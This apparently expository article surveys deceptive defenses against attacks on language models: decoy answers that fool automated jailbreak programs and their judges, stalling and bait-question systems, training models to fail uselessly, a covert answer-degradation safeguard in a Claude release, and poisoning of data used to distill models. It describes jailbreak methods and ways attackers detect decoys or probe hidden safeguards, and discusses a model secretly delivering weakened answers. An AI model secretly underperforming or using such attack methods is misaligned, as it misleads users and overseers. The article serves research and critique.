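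Against Vicuna, by contrast, 45 of AutoDAN-Turbo's 50 runs with decoys used nearly all their attempts and ended without reporting a success. Soosahabi and Namsani think the decoys distorted the scores that the program learns from. That would be a more lasting effect than an early stop, but the evidence is weak because there were only three real successes to prevent in this setting.

When the researchers simply told the modified Llama 3 to write misleading answers, it sometimes gave real help instead. A decoy generator has to discuss forbidden topics, so it needs a safeguard too.

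### Attackers who expect decoys

An attacker who knows about the decoys can make the judge stricter. Soosahabi and Namsani combined their six judges and varied how many had to accept an answer and how high their scores had to be. The table shows the loosest and strictest rules they tried, with a filter that misses 5% of forbidden answers.

| | Decoys accepted | Real answers rejected | Limit with 1 answer verified | Limit with 5 verified |
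|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest rule | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| Strictest rule | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

They emphasize that a stricter judge rejects more real answers. By their own figures, this trade-off seems to favor the attacker, because the strictest rule rejects 15% more of the real answers but makes an accepted answer five times as likely to be real. The provider's best protection is a better filter. If the filter missed only 1% of forbidden answers, the limits under the strictest rule would fall to 9% and 39%.

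They also warned PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative-looking answers with no usable content, and told it to give these low scores. When the judge accepted an answer, the program sent the same request three times and reported success only if at least two replies passed. With these precautions, 35 of the 50 runs against Vicuna still ended on a decoy, compared with 43 without them, and real successes rose from none to two. With the same precautions, the program had five real successes against open refusals, but with so few runs, the difference between two and five could easily be due to chance.

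The warned judge still accepted most decoys, much as warned red-teamers still attacked decoys in the Tularosa experiment. But nobody showed the judge any examples. Decoys with the same three parts in the same order would be easy to describe, and in Cordeiro and colleagues' tests, AI agents needed only a list of telltale signs to recognize nearly all honeypots.

### Decoys that a second model has approved

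Zhao and colleagues' defense, ProAct, tries to make each decoy convincing before sending it. It works in three steps:

1. One model reads the protected model's reply and checks whether it is a refusal. If it isn't, the reply goes out unchanged.
2. If it is, a second model writes a decoy. It sees only a short summary of the topic, which makes it less likely to give real help by accident.
3. A third model plays the part of the attacker's judge. If it finds the decoy unconvincing, it explains why and the second model tries again, up to a set limit.

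Many of the decoys present a meaningless string, such as emoji or hexadecimal, as encoded instructions. This works on a judge that scores an answer without decoding it, but an attacker could write a program in a few minutes to decode hexadecimal, which is a standard way of writing data.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, with four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. The table shows each model's average across the 16 combinations.

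| Protected model | Attack success without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 8% |

The defense's effect depended more on the attack program than on the model. Averaged over all models and collections, PAIR's success rate fell from 34% to under 1%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 85% to 42%. X-Teaming spreads its search over a whole conversation. The weakest results were against X-Teaming, whose success rate fell from 79% to 69% against Llama-3-8B on one collection and from 95% to 80% against Qwen2.5-32B on another.

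ProAct acts only when something has detected the misuse, so a conversation that never provokes a refusal doesn't trigger a decoy. This probably explains much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also tested a filter on GPT-4.1-mini's answers. X-Teaming succeeded between 8% and 26% of the time against the filter alone, and between 0% and 2% when the filter could also trigger decoys. The combination helped much less against DAGR, another attack program, which succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 46% against the filter alone.

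The choice of judge may also have helped ProAct. GPT-4.1-mini served as the attackers' judge and, with different instructions, as the model that approved the decoys, so ProAct tested its decoys on the same model they had to fool. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by giving 100 decoys to a judge based on GPT-5, which scored them 4.5 out of 5 on average, slightly below the 4.8 from a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini. That suggests the decoys can fool other models, though neither judge was warned about decoys, and attackers now have much stronger models to choose from.

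### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The attack success rates for ProAct come from the attack programs' own reports. A program reports success whenever its judge accepts an answer, so if the reports were taken literally, every decoy that fooled the judge would count as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues must have counted these cases as defenses, because the reported rates fell. In a separate analysis of one collection, they attribute 69% of successful defenses to decoys that fooled the judge. They don't explain how they distinguished these cases from attacks that really succeeded.

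The success rates without ProAct may also be too high. In Soosahabi and Namsani's tests with open refusals, the three attack programs recorded 84 successes, but only 41 were real. If Zhao and colleagues' programs made similar mistakes, part of ProAct's apparent benefit came from replacing answers that were already useless with decoys.

Judges make these mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives two examples. A rule based on standard refusal phrases counted a clear but unusually worded refusal as a successful jailbreak, and a model acting as judge counted an off-topic, defensive reply as a success. How researchers select answers also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a procedure that scores several answers to the same request and keeps the highest score. If the model used decoys, this procedure would tend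 to pick them, because they are designed to score highly.

Counting a fooled judge as a successful defense also assumes that the attack ends once the judge is fooled. A more realistic test would let the attacker check answers and keep trying after finding a fake. It would then measure the decoys' effect by how many answers the attacker had to check for each real one.

### Stalling, bait questions and rewording

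Other defenses use deception over the course of a conversation. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four AI agents. One stalls with short delays and vague replies, and another gives long, technical-sounding answers that suggest the attacker is close to success. A third records the attacker's behavior, and a fourth coordinates the others.

The HoneyTrap paper compares its system with four defenses that add safety instructions or other text to the prompt, using 100 prepared attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns. The table totals the paper's results for each type of attack.

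| Protected model | Successful attacks with the best other defense | With HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 10 |

Li and colleagues report that HoneyTrap reduced attack success by 44% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% on GPT-4, compared with the best alternative. These reductions amount to only three and two conversations, respectively. The advantage on the other two models is much clearer.

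They also report that HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53 to 67 of the 100 conversations, compared with about a third at most for the other defenses. But they count a conversation as misleading if a judge scores at least one reply as exactly 2 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). That score rates the replies and doesn't show whether any attacker believed them.

The claim that HoneyTrap wastes attackers' resources is similarly uncertain. Li and colleagues measure this by the amount of text processed in each conversation. Their figures, which they don't reconcile, range from about 39% more than with other defenses to 19.8 times as much. Processing text also takes few resources compared with verifying an answer in the real world.

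In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) use deception to find out what a user wants. Their system gives a safe answer and adds a bait question, which invites the user to say more about their plans without giving them anything usable. Someone with harmful intentions may reveal them by answering, and the system can then block the conversation. A second component rewrites any part of the main answer that someone could use to cause harm.

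This system stopped 98% of attacks in a preliminary test, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. However, the test contained no harmless conversations, so a system that blocked everyone would have scored 100%. Asking questions still has an advantage over decoy answers, because an honest user who is questioned unnecessarily usually loses only a moment.

*D-Judge* (2026) does more to avoid misleading the reader. It rewords the model's answers without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's judge scores the search's progress inaccurately. The researchers trained the rewording model on pairs of answers with the same meaning but different harmfulness scores. *D-Judge* reports that this substantially reduced the success of multi-turn attacks and preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

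In principle, honest users would learn the same things from the reworded answer as from the original, so this is the least risky form of deception here for them. But it gives the provider no protection once a harmful answer has got through, because a person who reads that answer can use it whatever score the judge gave.

### Training models to fail uselessly

All these defenses except rewording depend on detecting misuse. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train a model so that attacks its safeguards miss are more likely to produce useless answers.

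The training data pair each harmful request with a harmful answer and a decoy that covers the same topic but contains little anyone could use. Training discourages both answers. It also adds a preference for the decoy, using the loss

−ln σ(β(s_decoy − s_harmful − margin)),

where s is the average log-probability that the model gives to each piece of the answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training tries to make this loss small. With the default values of β = 2 and a margin of 0.5, the loss is 1.31 when both answers score equally and falls to 0.31 when the decoy's score is higher by 1. The model thus learns to rank a useless answer above a harmful one, while the rest of the training keeps both unlikely.

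Simko and colleagues added this to two existing defenses. One, which they call a threshold defense, penalizes a model for making harmful answers too likely. The other, circuit breakers, disrupts the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers. They then attacked the models with a program that keeps learning from a judge's scores. The table shows the average share of attacks that four judges counted as harmful. It also shows the share that one of those judges, instructed to look for usable help, counted as usable.

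| Model and defense | Harmful, without decoy training | Harmful, with it | Usable, without decoy training | Usable, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, threshold | 79% | 60% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 47% | 55% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, threshold | 74% | 53% | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breakers | 73% | 55% | 44% | 8% |

Decoy training helped in three of the four cases but made Llama 3 with circuit breakers worse. Simko and colleagues had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack, and they think the preference for decoys was too strong for that model.

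In a harsher test, the attacker could adjust the model's internal inputs by training them on harmful answers. Decoy training made three of the four combinations more vulnerable to this attack. For Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the attack's average success rate rose from 77% to 92%. The attack requires access to the model's inner workings, so it matters more for models that anyone can download than for those a provider runs on its own computers.

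Six AI safety researchers also rated the usefulness of a sample of answers from 0 to 4. The harmful training answers averaged 3.4 and the decoys 1.5, so the decoys weren't completely useless. Among answers that the attack program got from Qwen3, decoy training lowered the average from 2.4 to 1.7 with the threshold defense and from 2.0 to 0.8 with circuit breakers, though part of the drop with circuit breakers came from more frequent refusals.

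More realistic decoys may work better than obviously useless ones. Simko and colleagues created four sets of decoys, from obviously useless to nearly realistic, and trained threshold defenses on each. Among Llama 3's answers that one judge called harmful, the share that a second judge rated usable fell from 100% with the most useless set to 47% with the most realistic. They suggest that decoys have to resemble harmful answers closely enough to replace them. However, Qwen3 showed no clear pattern, and the second judge rated 76% of the most realistic decoys themselves as usable.

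This approach would also let a provider keep refusing openly. In the earlier example, suppose training made half of the answers that get past the filter useless, and the judge accepted these as often as real ones. An attacker who verified one accepted answer would then have a 50% chance of finding a real one. This is much weaker protection than decoys, which limit that chance to 5%, but everyone the filter flagged, rightly or wrongly, would get a truthful refusal.

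### Decoys that people read

None of the experiments described here tested decoys on human attackers. Wu and colleagues used jailbreaks that people had written earlier, and Simko and colleagues' raters scored finished answers, but nobody had to decide whether to trust an answer and act on it. Soosahabi and Namsani propose security contests with human players as future work, partly to find out whether merely believing that a model might use decoys deters people.

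Human attackers would probably recognize many of these decoys as fake. Raters in Simko and colleagues' study gave the decoys an average of 1.5 out of 4 for making sense, compared with 3.7 for the harmful answers. The low score was partly deliberate, because the instructions for writing the decoys required them to look like a joke to a human reader. ProAct's coded messages would fail as soon as someone decoded them.

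An obvious fake is unlikely to hurt an honest reader, but it won't delay an attacker who reads the accepted answers. A fake that could fool an expert would delay attackers longer but be more dangerous for everyone else. The decoys tested so far avoid this conflict because they fool only machines.

These decoys don't help an attacker, but acting on one can still cause harm. Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks for code to test a server for a known flaw, and the filter mistakes this for an attack. A decoy program might run without finding anything, and the engineer might then leave the server unprotected. A parent who asks how much of a medicine would poison a child, and gets an invented figure, might wait instead of calling a doctor. Even an actual attacker who follows invented chemical instructions could injure the neighbors. Simko and colleagues prohibit any mention of real chemicals,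 tools or quantities in their decoys, which reduces these dangers but also makes the decoys easier to recognize.

Wu and colleagues' system writes bait questions for topics that include suicide and self-harm. Some people who ask about these topics need an open refusal, which can direct someone in danger to help. A bait question that seems to go along with their plan could encourage them.

Soosahabi and Namsani did not study effects on honest users, and they accept that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary. They suggest that decoys may suit systems where programs interact only with other programs, since no person would be directly confused. That would protect people only if nobody later relied on the programs' output. An AI agent working for an honest user could mistake a decoy for a real answer as easily as an attacker's judge does, and pass it on as fact.

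## The hidden safeguards of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave weaker answers to some requests without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this policy in a long safety document and dropped it within days, after an outcry from honest users. Most of the game-theoretic models leave such users out.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on June 9. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners. Most of the safeguards were visible from the start. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check for distillation attempts and for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice.

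Requests aimed at developing frontier AI models got different treatment. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage from the original system card, the 319-page safety document that came with the model. Its examples were requests about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), about spreading training across many computers, and about designing AI chips. Fable 5 would go on answering these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. The card gave three examples of methods:

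- **Prompt modification** changes the request before the model answers it.
- **Steering vectors** are patterns that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behavior by training only a small number of its parameters.

This was hidden degradation rather than a decoy, because the passage mentions weaker answers but no deliberate errors. News reports were imprecise about the details. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a less capable model, although the original card had ruled this out.

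Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Within those organizations, the affected share could be much higher. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers. The share would be lower for heavy users, but still far more than 0.03%.

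Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop people who ignore the terms. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

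### The objections and the reversal

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared it would hamper people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

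Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible did not address their objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that the safe course would be for the leading lab to stop using its own best model for frontier research while everyone else kept access.

Anthropic announced the reversal on June 10, the day after the release, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps would now go openly to Opus 4.8. Developers using the programming interface (API) would by default get a refusal with a reason. The company revised the system card on June 11.

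The visible version ran only briefly. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 was available again by July 1.

### Does hiding a safeguard keep attackers from learning?

Anthropic's developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, explained why the company originally hid the safeguards in a post reproduced by *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

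This claim about how attackers learn is somewhat persuasive. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a visible flag an oracle because an attacker can test any wording against it. To compensate, the provider has to flag a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones.

A simple model shows how much hiding flags could help. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from most blatant to most innocent, and the safeguard catches every version up to some point. If flags are visible, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half the list and repeat. Ten requests are enough to find the boundary, because 2^10 is 1,024.

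If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the model has been weakened. Suppose the full-strength model completes a test task 80% of the time and the weakened one 50%. The attacker then needs about 60 tries per version to be 99.5% sure which one is answering, so the ten steps take about 600 tries. That is a large increase, but not much of an obstacle to a well-funded lab. The distillation campaign in Anthropic's threat report began with more than 12,000 test requests.

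The provider could make the weakening harder to notice by making it smaller. If the success rate fell only from 80% to 75%, the attacker would need about 1,800 tries per version to detect the difference. But such a small drop would barely hinder the attacker. A larger drop would give more protection, but it would also be easier to detect.

As with decoys, hidden degradation helps most when answers are expensive to check. For example, a flaw in a plan for a large training run may appear only after weeks of costly computing. Frontier AI development includes a lot of such work, so it was a fairly good choice of subject for Anthropic. But attackers can test for degradation more quickly by asking questions in the same field whose answers they already know, or by giving the same task to Opus 4.8 and seeing whether Fable 5 does any better.

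Anthropic had also told everyone, including the labs it wanted to slow down, which topics to distrust the model's answers on. Unlike a decoy, a weakened answer still withholds help from an attacker who knows the policy, but so does a visible switch to a weaker model. The only added benefits of secrecy are slower probing and any effort attackers waste on answers they wrongly trust.

Anthropic withdrew the measure before anyone could study how attackers responded to it, but the visible cybersecurity safeguards offer some indirect evidence. Mowshowitz reports that testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get an answer to a single offensive cybersecurity request, and two days to extend the method to longer tasks. About 2,000 private attempts by others against Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request). So skilled attackers can get past a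 visible safeguard while most others fail, but these tests don't show how much the visible flags helped.

Anthropic responded openly to a later jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that led to the export controls in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also published a detailed list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not designed to stop. Such a list can be public, like a guard's odds, without revealing how the classifier will treat any particular wording.

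### Half of the deceived may be innocent

The filter in the earlier example wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests. Even a filter that wrongly flags only 0.1% can mislead as many honest users as attackers when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is misuse and that the filter catches 95% of misuse. Out of a million requests, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 misuse requests and 999 of the 999,000 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged requests would be honest.

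After a visible refusal, those 999 users could appeal or go elsewhere, but they have no reason to if they don't know their answers were weakened. The provider also learns less, because users can't report flags they don't know about. ClaudeDevs asked users to report mistaken flags and said the reports help tune the classifiers.

Anthropic's argument was that a visible safeguard would have to flag more honest requests. Suppose it flags ten times as many.

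| Out of 1 million requests | Misuse flagged | Honest requests flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and narrow | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| Visible and broad | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

Among flagged users, the hidden version is better for honest ones if being deceived harms them less than ten times as much as being openly switched to a weaker model. The open switch seems to do fairly little harm. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical computing tasks, Anthropic found that safeguards switched Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 still scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. Deception may also do little harm when the task is small, but a research team that bases a training run on a weakened answer could lose weeks of work.

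The table also leaves out users whose answers the safeguard never weakens. All models sometimes give poor answers, and once users know that a provider secretly weakens some answers, they can't rule out that a poor one was deliberate. Suppose the model does badly on 5% of honest requests anyway and every weakened answer looks bad. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the bad answers that honest users see are deliberate, so most users would have little reason to worry.

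If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the requests from an honest researcher whose work resembles frontier AI development, then 1,000 requests produce 50 deliberately weakened answers and about 48 that are bad for ordinary reasons. About half of the bad answers are therefore deliberate, but the researcher can't tell them apart from the ordinary failures.

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work on building models. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology and cybersecurity. He thought the inconsistency made the measure look like a way to protect the company's lead. Soroush Fadaeimanesh, replying to ClaudeDevs, pointed out that a silent safeguard also prevented anyone evaluating models from knowing whether test results were comparable, whereas visible switches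 between models let testers separate the results by model.

Users also have no way to check the provider's figures. Mowshowitz notes that many people were confident that the true rate was far above 0.03%. He accepts the logic of the probing argument but thinks the harm from suspicion outweighs it. He argues that having users worry about 3% of their requests is much worse than a visible switch in 0.3% of cases. In a million requests, users would worry about 30,000 because of 300 hidden interventions, compared with 3,000 visible switches. The 3% is his guess, but the comparison shows how a very precise safeguard can still do widespread damage.

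Mowshowitz also notes in Anthropic's defense that every AI company trains its models in ways that weaken some answers without telling users. But a weakness from training usually affects everyone who asks the same thing, so outside testers can find it and users can plan around it. A safeguard that reacts to particular requests may weaken the answers a researcher relies on without affecting test results.

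Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes a simpler version of the objection from a Reddit user, who considered a refusal "fair enough" but compared the hidden measure to taking customers' money and poisoning their code. "Poisoning" overstates the measure described in the system card, but a customer who gets worse code than expected, without explanation, can't rule it out.

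### What the developers' own rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that prohibit their models from secretly holding back. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, lets Claude decline all or part of a task without giving a reason. But Claude should not deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which the constitution treats as a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere, even if a business that has built a product on Claude instructs it not to.

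OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, has similar rules. By default, a model should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out information that would change their understanding. Once it takes on a task, it should do its best or point out where the result falls short.

These rules cover what the model chooses to do, but a provider can weaken a model without the model choosing to do worse. A model weakened by a steering vector might try its hardest and honestly present a poor answer as its best. The hidden safeguard could therefore have followed the letter of the constitution while leaving the user just as misled as if Claude had held back on purpose. The distinction makes no practical difference to the user, and Lambert ignored it when he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

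Anthropic reports that it gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed it during their development. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic considered the main ones resolved before the launch, and it says that Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement. Early prototypes had made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, with signs of apparent distress, but the launched version did not increase those signs. Such repeated failures could also have revealed the safeguard to anyone watching for it.

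### False positives after the reversal

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that keeping the safeguard robust would temporarily increase false positives. The visible safeguards were already sensitive. Anthropic said in the launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, so up to one in 20 did.

Later updates reduced the errors in other fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports that a new version cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards still triggered more readily than Claude Opus 5's because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

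These improvements weaken the case for secrecy, since Anthropic made visible safeguards more precise within a few months. But a classifier can also produce fewer false positives by letting more misuse through, so a fair comparison would need both the false positive rate and the rate of missed misuse.

The figures also don't cover the safeguard that caused the dispute. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card and the introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) discuss safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development. The revised card for Fable 5 says the AI-development classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it gives no new estimate to replace the 0.03%. Researchers can at least count the visible switches in their own work, which they could not do when the safeguard was hidden.

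## Misleading those who copy a model through its answers

A company that copies a model by distillation trains its own model on the original's answers, so it needs a great many of them, while someone who wants malware may need only one good answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. A safeguard that blocks 99% of requests will eventually fail against a jailbreaker who keeps trying, but it leaves a copier with 1% of the data it asked for.

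### Few copiers, millions of requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
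| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Game theory suits this problem because the attackers are few, persistent and responsive to what the provider does. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The attackers bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

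Copiers need to send many requests, which makes them easier to detect. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. A provider can therefore judge the campaign as a whole, which it can't do with a jailbreaker who sends one request and leaves.

Copiers also find out only after training whether their data is any good. This should favor deception, which works best when checking is expensive, but a copier can check a whole batch at once by training a small model on a sample. If such a trial cost $20,000, it would add only about 0.15 cents to the cost of each of 13 million answers. A patient copier can afford that, though the delay may gain the provider some days or weeks.

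### Spoiling the data

Years before ChatGPT, researchers were trying to spoil the data used to copy models. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that they could copy models behind paid prediction services by sending requests and using the exact probabilities returned with each answer. Later defenses altered those probabilities. An image classifier that calculated a 90% probability of "cat" might report 55% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". Honest users who wanted only the best label still got the right one, but a copy trained on the altered probabilities learned to overestimate how much cats resemble dogs.

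Copiers could respond by keeping the labels and ignoring the probabilities. They could also repeat a request and average the replies to reduce the effect of random alterations. If each reported figure was typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent replies to the same request would be off by about one percentage point. Giving the same altered reply every time prevents this, but the copier can still look for other evidence, such as a second model's answers.

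Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is more valuable to copiers than the answers alone. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) presents a method designed to make the reasoning bad training material without making the model's answers worse.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The provider keeps a small proxy model that stands in for the copier's student, and a second version of the proxy with its parameters shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the relevant tasks. Each candidate token x then gets a score:

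Δ(x) = [log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x)] / ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. A positive score means that the worse version finds the token more likely, so training on that token should push a student toward being worse. The provider draws the next token with a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(λΔ(x)), where p(x) is the original model's probability and λ sets the strength of the poison.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, and the second token's probability rises to 64%. A token with almost no probability under the original model stays very unlikely unless its score is extreme, so the text should remain plausible.

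Savani and colleagues point out that the threat of copying encourages providers to hide probabilities and summarize reasoning. If poisoning worked, a provider could keep showing everyone the full reasoning, which would help honest users who want to see how the model reached its answer.

The reasoning doesn't always stay readable, though. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch languages partway through its reasoning about an English question. The final answer could still be right, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss the problem. Antidistillation sampling also has to run the proxy while the model generates text, which takes extra computation.

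A later method, from *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewrites the model's reasoning. The paper compares this method with DOGe (2025), which retrains only the last layer to make the model's outputs differ as much as possible from a proxy student's while keeping the model's task performance the same.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats the problem as a game. The provider alters the reasoning to make the copy as bad as possible, within a limit on how detectable the changes may be, while the copier trains the best student it can on the result. The method targets "thought anchors", sentences that have an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning. Students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than those trained on the original.

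### How copiers clean the data

A limit on detectability matters because copiers can discard a lot of data. Suppose that 10% of a million answers are poisoned, and that a filter catches 80% of those but also throws out 10% of the good ones. The copier keeps 810,000 good answers and 20,000 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share falls from 10% to 2.4%. The copier can easily replace the 90,000 lost good answers by making more requests. A jailbreaker who gets only a few real answers can't discard good ones so freely.

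Checking final answers is easy in mathematics and programming, but it won't catch poison that leaves those answers correct. Making the answers wrong, however, may do little harm to the copy. Snorkel AI, a data company, describes a study in which training student models on reasoning that always led to a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by only 3.2%. Replacing 67% of the digits in the reasoning with random ones lowered it by 4.3%. A student can apparently learn how to approach a problem from an example with wrong facts, so a decoy that would ruin a chemist's experiment might still be useful training data.

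Copiers can also repair the student afterward. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing antidistillation sampling at three strengths on students that then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The students had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models that large companies train. But direct feedback on which reasoning works would plausibly correct bad habits learned from poisoned examples, and companies that build reasoning models normally use reinforcement learning anyway.

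### The fake tools in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, users discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A programmer, alex000kim, found a setting in it called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. Under certain conditions, the program would add a field to its requests to Anthropic's server, asking for "fake_tools". Tools here are functions that a model can call, such as one that searches files, and the model receives a written definition of each.

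The leaked code shows that Claude Code could make this request, that Anthropic could switch the feature on and off remotely, and that the feature covered only people who used Claude Code from the command line and connected directly to Anthropic. alex000kim concluded that the server would silently insert fake tool definitions into the model's instructions to pollute the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model. The names in the code make that a reasonable reading. But this code runs on users' computers, so it can't show what the server did with the request, what the fake tools looked like, or whether they ever made a copied model worse.

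It is also unclear how the decoys would reach a copier. If the server adds them after the request arrives, a recording of the traffic won't contain them, and they could affect the copy only through Claude's replies, for instance if Claude tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Honest users would have had the same false definitions in their sessions, because no condition in the code depended on signs of copying.

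This defense became much weaker once it was exposed. The copier's own computer sent the request for decoys, so the copier could turn it off, and alex000kim estimated that anyone serious would find a way to do so after about an hour with the code. A copier could also look for decoys in data it had already collected by checking for tools that the real program doesn't have. A defender can publish the odds of a guard being at each location without weakening the defense, but this defense depended on nobody knowing what triggered the decoys. Anthropic could strengthen it by having the server determine on its own when to add them.

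### Advice to "subtly alter responses"

In September 2026, the US government openly recommended deception. The joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cybersecurity) and FBI (federal police), advises American AI companies to detect suspicious activity, share information with one another, and "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers to reduce the benefit of copying.

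The agencies say that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's defenses at the time evidently did not stop this copying.

But the agencies also say that copiers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Suppose a provider spoils 20% of the answers it gives to a suspicious account, and the copier mixes in 20 questions whose answers it already knows. The copier would miss the spoiling only if all 20 answers came back correct, and the chance of that is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the provider spoils only 1% of answers, the chance rises to 82%, but so few spoiled answers would probably not harm the copy. Subtler changes that leave the final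 answers correct would pass this test, and the copier would need a trial training run to find them.

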